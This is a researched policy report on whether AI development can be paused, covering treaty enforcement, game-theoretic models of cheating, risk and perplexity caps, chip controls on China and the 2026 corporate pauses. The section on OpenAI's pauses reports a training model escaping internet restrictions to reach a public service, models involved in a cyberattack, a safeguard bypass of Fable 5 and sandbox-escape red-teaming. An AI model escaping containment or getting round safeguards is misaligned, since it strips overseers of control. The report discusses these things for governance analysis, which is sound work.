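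A ban becomes much harder to enforce once a dangerous model exists, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The largest openly available models are about one terabyte in size, small enough to fit on an ordinary portable drive. A developer could delete its copies, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no others exist. Inspectors who had only needed to monitor large data centers would then have to monitor small ones too.

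Barnett also warns that there may be no visible point of no return, because nobody can say exactly how many untracked chips are too many or reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The recommended precautions are therefore steps governments could take without deciding on a ban: tracking AI chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, and developing ways to monitor how data centers use their chips.

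This argument implies that advanced AI may become impossible to prevent, but that it can still be prevented now. How much time is left depends on which models count as dangerous. Barnett includes models that can substantially help to develop catastrophic ones, and the strongest models of late 2026 may already be close to that. But their developers have not published the files, so containing those models would still involve a handful of companies rather than everyone with a few chips. Containment would be much harder than preventing the models' creation, though probably not hopeless.

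### How long could rivals trust each other?

A ban that begins in time can still fail if a country cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months ahead. The less advanced country, the follower, could catch up by cheating. It would progress partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, but copying gets slower as the gap closes, so catching up from the start of the pause would take 12 months.

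Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret project begun later therefore has more hardware and needs less time, which leaves the other country less time to notice and respond.

Gan then asks how good the monitoring has to be. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a country gets 2.5 if both comply and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If the other country catches it in time, both return to racing and the cheater gets 1.0. A 32% chance of getting caught in time makes cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that 32% chance, and faster inspections cost more.

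| Months into the pause | Follower's time to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 18 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

In Gan's example, the fastest inspections worth paying for take 18 months on average to find cheating. The agreement can last until month 18.9, after which good enough monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If each country also does safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs are halved instead, it can last until month 31.8, but if they double, the agreement is unworkable from the start.

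All of these periods are shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under that plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. With Gan's numbers, the time to catch up would be about one month by the end of a five-year pause, and inspectors would need to find cheating within about three months on average. This comparison is rough because Plan A would stop at a higher level of capability than Gan's example.

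The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use its temporary lead in a conflict. In the same model, the leader still reaches the final level of AI first even if the follower cheats for a full three years and the leader does nothing until its planned restart. If only the final level matters, that kind of cheating gains the follower nothing, and the model gives much weaker support for the dates.

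The effect of a pause depends on whether it stops training or the growth of compute. If nobody added chips, the time to catch up in Gan's model would not shrink. Similarly, the MIRI agreement lets its governing council limit chip production so that countries don't build up capacity they could use after leaving. But better algorithms would still shorten the time to catch up, so a lasting agreement would again have to restrict research. Chips that accumulate during a pause might also cause a jump in AI capabilities when it ends, a problem known as overhang.

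### Limits on risk

Some proposals limit risk instead of compute. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, combined with a deadline that allows no level of capability to arrive more than a year late. The model includes the deadline because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

In Gan's model, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The final system is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. This would take 17.2 months if a lab devoted all its compute to safety, or about 2.9 months per halving. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so a lab cannot meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is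 less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

One way to keep both promises is to do the safety research first. Compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts development a year late can follow its original schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety and customers. At the lowest productivity for which both promises can be kept this way, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

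This is designed to cause a one-year delay. If safety research were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, meeting the ceiling would take at least 14 years, and a government would have to abandon either the ceiling or the deadline. If it kept the ceiling and safety research produced nothing useful, the final system would never be legal. A risk ceiling without a deadline could therefore become a permanent ban even if nobody intended one. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and companies would have a strong interest in optimistic estimates.

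### Limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding.

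Limits of this kind need a way to measure models. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki had suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower number means a better model.

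A perplexity limit avoids the main weakness of a compute cap. If a company finds a more efficient way to train models on text, a compute cap lets it build a better model, whereas a perplexity limit makes it stop after using less compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it better than compute alone, for this sort of reason.

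Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but raised three objections to using the measure as a limit. The measure misses much of what makes models capable, because it describes a model before reinforcement learning. It is easy to game. It would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which would improve their models without using up any of the allowance.

The last objection seems the most serious, because reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress. Developers could comply fully with a perplexity limit for years while their models kept getting more capable. Regulators could add tests of finished models, but developers can train models for those tests.

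Altman and Brockman expect companies to pass these limits one by one, so their proposal is mainly a way to slow down. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, which would make the halt permanent if adequate safeguards never arrived. But they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and the agreement they want among companies has no inspectors or penalties comparable to those in the MIRI draft. If only American companies kept to it, the delay might be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

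## What have deliberate attempts to slow AI achieved so far?

No government has adopted any of the proposed treaties or caps on training compute. The evidence about deliberate slowdowns comes from smaller attempts: an open letter, limits on chip exports, an order against one company, pauses that another company imposed on itself, and local campaigns against data centers. Only the letter was meant to slow AI development everywhere.

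### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using products already on the market.

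According to The Decoder, the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers at DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

No leading company announced a pause. *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher*, a commentary in The Conversation supporting the letter, cites a Microsoft executive who reportedly described "very, very high" pressure to release new models to the public quickly. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticized the letter and did not present this as a response to it.

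Even so, no company released a model clearly more powerful than GPT-4 during the six months. That doesn't show that the pause worked, because a model takes longer than six months to develop. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than half a year testing it before release. The companies did much of the work on GPT-4's successors during the months when the letter asked them to stop, and released those models later.

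The letter was a request without enforcement, and it had no visible effect on training. No government imposed a moratorium, so the effect of one is untested.

### Chip controls on China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It has tightened the rules several times since, with some reversals. These controls are the longest-running attempt to slow anyone's AI development, and the only one whose effects have been measured well.

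*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes two measures of how far behind a country is. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Most published estimates are backward-looking, because measuring the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

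On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, averaging seven. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

Other measures suggest a smaller gap. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, but a small difference in scores can mean a gap of many months if scores are rising slowly. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In a broader ranking of text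 models, it beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. However, a model can match the leaders at one skill and be months behind at others.

The controls might have made Chinese companies progress more slowly, or they might have left them a fixed distance behind. If Chinese companies had been seven months behind at the start of 2023 and then progressed at 80% of the American speed, they would have been 15 months behind forty months later, in May 2026. CAISI's estimate of eight months fits a fixed lag better.

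The difference in what models can do can grow even if the gap between them in months stays the same. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model eight months behind the frontier could complete tasks a little under half as long as those the frontier model could. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it can complete tasks only about a fifth as long.

### How much of the gap do the controls explain?

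None of these estimates separates the controls from other causes. A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of compute could account for the whole gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. With Whitfill and colleagues' coefficient of 0.45, a model trained with a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms can complete tasks about 35% as long. That is a lag of one and a half doublings in task length, or about ten months at the older pace and five at the recent one.

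But the controls are not the only reason for the shortage. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, so American companies would probably have bought far more chips even under free trade. The controls also had gaps. Nvidia sold a modified chip, the H800, in China until late 2023, and DeepSeek used it to train the model that made the company famous. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The controls therefore probably explain less than the full seven months, unless Chinese companies would have been ahead without them.

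A stronger test began on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in third countries. Several companies soon reported or expected delays:

- Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).
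- Z.AI, the company formerly called Zhipu AI, has delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).
- Tencent said its next model would be late. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, as EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports.

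If Moonshot's progress really halved while American companies kept their pace, an eight-month gap would grow to 14 months within a year. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a smaller lag of up to nine months, which is well within the range Epoch AI has already observed.

Even a clear widening would be hard to attribute to the new rule. OpenAI and Anthropic were tightening their defenses against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, around the same time. Distillation lets a company that is behind make up for some of the compute it lacks, so both changes should slow Chinese companies, and nobody can yet say how much each contributes. The rule may also weaken later controls. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who said that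 demand for cheap AI services could speed up the move to Chinese chips.

The controls delayed Chinese AI, but they did not restrain the American companies at the frontier. They may even have sped those companies up slightly by leaving more chips for them to buy. Advanced AI arrives when the first developer builds it, so the controls are much weaker evidence that the world can postpone it than they first appear.

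### The withdrawals and pauses of 2026

In 2026 the American companies at the frontier faced restraints of their own, some from the government and some that they chose.

| Episode | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department order, June | All use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at first | 19 days; about two weeks for some US organizations using Mythos 5 | Use of Anthropic's other models |
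| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, also announced in August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on August 18 | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | 6 to 11 days, depending on the start date | Security work |

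Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a letter that, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the models anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

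The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

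The order delayed the use of two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones, although losing access may have slowed some foreign employees' work. Bove (2026) judged in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the models' return restored the situation of two weeks earlier. The main lasting change was Anthropic's promise to give the government expanded early access to test its most capable models before release.

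OpenAI accepted a similar restriction. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 the company confirmed it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework the government completed in August is voluntary in name only. But if government review adds a month to each release while companies keep training new models, the public will get every model a month late, and the delay won't grow from one model to the next.

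The June order shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market worldwide within hours. It needed no new law, and an official told Congress that it had not required an interagency review either, according to S&P Global (2026). But the order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. Nobody could recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, once people had copied it. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 in that form less than four weeks after the government lifted its order.

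### Why OpenAI stopped, and what it cost

OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own security. In July, its models were involved in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. In August, it found that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules.

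OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, during which the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety.

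A second halt followed in September, after a model in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20, but Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company decided to pause on September 25. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and training resumed on October 1 without internet access, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

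Both pauses delayed research as well as release, but at 20 to 25 days in total, they were too short to show up in any measure of AI progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and OpenAI made no progress during the pauses, the tasks its models could complete at any later date would be 12% to 15% shorter than without the pauses. That difference is far smaller than METR's uncertainty about a single model's time horizon.

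The new safeguards may cause as much delay as the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored work. If the company monitored everything it did, it would need 1.2 times as much compute for the same results. With effective compute growing elevenfold a year, it would make up the difference in about four weeks. This delay would happen only once, and four weeks is probably an overestimate because much of the company's compute goes to work that isn't monitored.

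Repeated pauses would cause more delay. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. If the company lost 25 days every quarter, it would work at about 73% of its former pace, and a goal four years away would take five and a half years. OpenAI also set itself a new requirement during the September halt. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

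Rivals did not join the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a global pause in June. But in August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). As in the stag hunt, a company can favor a pause that binds everyone and still refuse to stop alone. OpenAI stopped anyway, which counts against the strict version of Vinge's argument, though a two-week pause sets a company back much less than a two-year one.

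### Data centers

Campaigns against data centers have blocked more construction than deliberate attempts to slow AI have. Most of the campaigners are worried about electricity bills, water, noise or land, and many would be satisfied if the developer built somewhere else.

Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers in the United States, estimated that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that they blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the following three months. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Those projects would have used about 4.7 gigawatts of electricity.

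These dollar totals do not translate directly into lost compute, because they mix canceled projects with late ones and count the full value of projects that would have taken years to build. Developers can also apply elsewhere. Suppose each community has a 60% chance of rejecting a data center, and each rejection delays the developer by six months. The developer will face an average of 1.5 rejections before a community accepts, for an average delay of nine months. The chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.6%. The big cloud companies raised their investment plans during 2026.

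Local opposition could still cause a much longer delay if it became national or if communities' decisions stopped being independent. A state law would block many sites at once, and it would last longer than a company's pause because nobody would need to renew it every few weeks.

### Bills in Congress

The 2026 incidents led to several proposals for stronger federal powers. An article on Rep. Lieu's website discusses one, the AI Kill Switch Act. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three others, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

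| Proposal | Notable power or limit |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a deliberate slowdown because it could restrain development as well as release, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time, from about one work week to more than seven months.

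President Trump has shown little interest in a slowdown. In September he agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown by then.

### Two readings of the record

People who think advanced AI cannot be prevented can point out that every halt in frontier AI development ended within weeks. When OpenAI stopped, its main rival carried on. The one policy that has lasted for years left China only months behind and did not slow the leaders. A worldwide ban looks hopeless if companies and governments cannot maintain even small restraints.

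The people who imposed these halts never intended them as bans. The Commerce Department lifted its order after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, and OpenAI resumed training after it had repaired its defenses. The fact that these halts ended therefore doesn't show that a permanent one is impossible. No government has yet tried to stop the development of advanced AI, so there is no example of such an attempt failing.

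No major government has seriously tried to stop AI since the 2023 letter, which is some evidence about political will. If the chance of such an attempt had been 50% each year, the chance of seeing none by December 2026 would be about 8%. With a yearly chance of 10%, it would be 68%. So governments were probably not close to acting for most of this period, but a small yearly chance fits the evidence well. That chance may have risen during 2026, when an administration opposed to slowing AI nevertheless withdrew two models and members of Congress drafted powers to block others.

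## After a delay, does progress catch up, resume or never restart?

OpenAI's halts in 2026 lasted days or weeks, too short to show what a long halt would do. If governments stopped AI companies from training larger models for three years, advanced AI might arrive three years late, on its original date, or never. The outcome would depend on how much work carried on during the pause and whether people were able and willing to start again.

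### Paths out of a three-year pause

Hardware would probably keep improving during a pause, because other industries also buy chips. If computing power per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, a fixed budget would buy about 2.7 times (1.4³) as much computing power after a three-year pause. Companies could use this extra computing power, or overhang, at once.

Effective compute would have grown much more in three normal years. With Genewein and colleagues' yearly factors of 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, it would have grown 10.5-fold a year (1.4 × 2.5 × 3). The table shows the best model's effective compute, starting from 1 when the pause begins. It ignores the months needed to train a new model and assumes that growth returns to 10.5-fold a year after any restart.

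| Path | Just before the pause ends | Just after | Three years later | Delay that survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | 1,158 | 1,158 | 1.3 million | None |
| Full catch-up | 1 | 1,158 | 1.3 million | None |
| Hardware and algorithms pile up | 1 | 74 | 86,000 | 1 year 2 months |
| Only hardware piles up | 1 | 2.7 | 3,200 | 2 years 7 months |
| Resumption from the same point | 1 | 1 | 1,158 | 3 years |
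| No restart | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

The 2.7-fold jump equals only about five months of normal progress. To catch up fully, companies would also need better algorithms, and they would have to expand their data centers as fast as if training were still allowed. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead describes a gradual, partial return to the old trend.

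If advanced AI was close when a pause began, it would arrive late even if progress later caught up fully. A system due one year after the pause began would have to wait until the third year, while one due after five years would still arrive on time.

The delay can also keep growing after the pause ends. *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), an investor's forecast, describes a scenario in which an international agency slows AI progress fivefold for two years from the start of 2028. Regulation then holds progress to half its unrestricted rate. In 2030, AI revenue is about 1.8 years behind where it would have been without the pause. The lag grows to 3.5 years by 2035 and 5.5 years by 2040. The halved rate is an assumption, but the scenario shows that the rules left in place after a pause could cause more delay than the pause itself.

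### Would chips and ideas really pile up?

People worry about overhang mostly because the jump would be sudden. With Whitfill and colleagues' coefficient of 0.45, full catch-up would increase the length of tasks AI can complete from one work week to about 24 weeks, as soon as companies had trained new models. If hardware alone had accumulated during the delay, the length would increase to about a week and a half. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that explosive advances after a pause might be riskier than steady ones. People would also miss the chance to learn from living with the weaker systems in between.

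But companies buy chips because they expect to use them. *Financial costs of an AI pause* assumes that spending on AI training would fall by 90% at first, and predicts an immediate 56% drop in the value of semiconductor companies. Cheaper computing would encourage people to run existing models more, offsetting some of the lost demand. Still, chipmakers facing such a drop would probably build fewer factories, so the hardware overhang could be smaller than the table suggests.

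Better algorithms account for the larger part of the jump, and how much they improve during a pause depends on what the law forbids. Researchers who could still run small experiments would find some improvements. Little overhang would build up if the pause also restricted research and chip production. Regulators could also spread the jump over several years by raising the limit on training in steps.

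A ban on large training runs alone would therefore probably lead to partial catch-up.

### Does a pause kill the investment?

Some people fear the opposite, that AI progress would not recover. The pseudonymous wolajacy argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (LessWrong, November 30, 2026) that only two fundamental forces drive AI progress, Moore's law and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of the market. A pause would break that momentum, and wolajacy thinks it would be difficult to restore. A pause therefore "probably equals an AI winter", with only Moore's law left to drive progress.

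Taken literally, this argument implies a long delay. If effective compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would still happen, but it would take about 21 years instead of three. The argument leaves out improvements in algorithms. If those continued at their usual pace, the wait would fall to under five years, though it would fall by less if companies could not afford experiments.

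Past cases mostly suggest that progress would restart. AI funding returned after both AI winters. An essay in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, *AI泡沫破裂后的机会窗口* (2026), points out that Britain's railway crash in the 1840s left a network that connected the national market, and that undersea cables laid during the dot-com boom later carried the mobile internet and cloud computing. AI's power lines and buildings could survive in the same way. Its chips would be less useful later because they go out of date in years rather than decades. The comparison is also imperfect because investors had abandoned those industries, whereas a pause would prohibit part of the AI industry.

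The fall in AI shares in late 2026 is a small test of the momentum argument. Cahn (2026), an early-stage investor, reported in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* that the market was "nosediving" while AI capabilities were jumping. But share prices had fallen only recently and the biggest companies were still spending heavily, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if the money stopped.

A pause would also leave companies with products that people pay for. *Financial costs of an AI pause* projects that AI revenue would fall by 2% in the first year of a pause and grow by a third in the second. It predicts an immediate fall of 27.8% in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which shrinks to 17.6% after a year. The length of the pause hardly changes the immediate fall, which is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. These figures come from one investor's model,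 which assumes, among other things, that markets expect the economy to grow by 30% a year by 2040 if there is no pause.

They also assume that investors expect development to resume in 2030. Investors who know roughly when a pause will end have a reason to keep a company in business until then. Wolajacy's argument seems strongest for an open-ended ban, which gives investors no such reason.

### How a temporary pause could become permanent

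Governments might also never lift the ban. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong, including a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" and one that officials keep extending without ever making it permanent.

He offers two explanations for why a delay might be extended endlessly. One is that people give too much weight to immediate costs. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may hesitate at the edge, then hesitate just as much a minute later. Governments could likewise postpone the launch of superintelligence each time the date came around. The other is that the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, so they could reasonably prefer to wait a few decades. By then, a new group would be in charge with the same reason to wait, so the delay could continue without anyone being inconsistent.

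Fear of overhang could add to this. If hardware kept improving 1.4-fold a year during a ban, lifting the ban would allow a 2.7-fold jump after three years and a 29-fold jump after ten, so each extension would make restarting more frightening.

The chance of lifting the ban would then shrink over time. If that chance starts at 20% a year and shrinks by 20% a year as people get used to the ban, the ban has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of lasting forever. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

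Limits on nuclear power became entrenched in Italy and the United States, but other countries kept building reactors, so a country that changed its mind could buy one. Japan rearmed because of a foreign power. A worldwide ban on AI would leave no outside country to supply or prompt such a restart.

Bostrom similarly distinguishes between kinds of pause. If the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that stigmatizes superintelligence rather than from a technical judgment. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most other cases.

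### Waiting can also weaken the brakes

Barnett, by contrast, warns that governments that wait too long may lose the power to stop AI development. A pause does not necessarily preserve that power. Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which a ban lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can govern it. If algorithms kept improving at their usual pace, the cost of a given training run could fall a millionfold in about ten years. With hardware improvements alone, the same drop would take 41 years.

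A pause can use up political support too. Bostrom suggests that if it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more.

These dangers are hard to avoid at the same time. A ban that covers chips and research everywhere would hold longest, but it would also destroy the skills, companies and rival projects that might restart progress. Governments that want to delay AI without preventing it would have to preserve enough of the industry to restart it, which would also leave enough for someone to break the rules.

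### Now, later or never

The value of a pause depends heavily on whether it ends. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure aging and most disease.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

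(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below about 97%.

The answer changes once people can wait. Each year of waiting costs some of them their lives, but safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Suppose the risk starts at p and research removes a fraction g of what remains each year. The best wait, in years, is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where r = −ln(1 − g), m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting is not worthwhile. The formula gives these waits:

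| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | None | None | None | 20 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. Waiting is nearly useless if the research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

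The same model shows how much it matters if a delay might become permanent. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and research halves it each year. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 3.9 years gives about 1,231. If the pause has a probability q of never ending, in which case people get their ordinary 40 years, waiting is better only if

(1 − q) × 1,231 + q × 40 > 700,

so q must be below 45%. With an initial risk of 20% it must be below 12%, and with a risk of 5%, below about 0.3%. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe therefore has good reason to oppose even a short pause that might become permanent, while someone who thinks it is as likely as not to kill everyone can accept a large chance of that.

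Bostrom concludes from his more detailed models that a pause should come late. He expects safety research to go fastest once the system exists and researchers can test it, so he recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the pause debate, describes a similar "surgical pause" just before dangerous AI is built and warns that a long pause would let rivals catch up. A late pause would achieve the same safety in less time, but it would leave very little margin for misjudging how close the danger was.

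### Whose lives does the model count?

The model counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. It treats human extinction as the loss of those people's remaining years and gives no weight to the generations that would have followed. Bostrom states this assumption explicitly and leaves a view that includes future generations for later work. In a note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

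This assumption greatly affects the timing. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of a launch against the background risk of human extinction. It supposes that the danger falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if people wait until the danger is down to about 1%. In Bostrom's formula, the same rate of safety progress justifies launching at about 19%, because an individual is much more likely to die in a given year than a species is to go extinct. Starting from a 50% risk, people would wait 38 years under Binder's model and nine under Bostrom's. Binder notes that most actors probably care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and so will take larger risks than are best for everyone.

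In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom can't escape responsibility by describing the results as mere calculations. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The accusation is partly fair, because although Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, slogans such as the comparison with surgery are likely to spread more widely than that caveat. But working out what one moral view implies is ordinary philosophy, and many people do care mostly about those already alive.

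Häggström's deeper objection is that many people want their descendants to have a future, or don't value a very long life as much as the model assumes. In the simplest version of the model, an immediate launch with a 95% chance of killing everyone raises life expectancy from 40 years to 70. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does test a version in which each extra year counts for less than the one before. With a degree of caution taken from health economics (0.26), the highest acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice falls only to about 93%, if the two lifespans are treated as certain. A much more cautious person, at 0.9, would accept no more than 30%.

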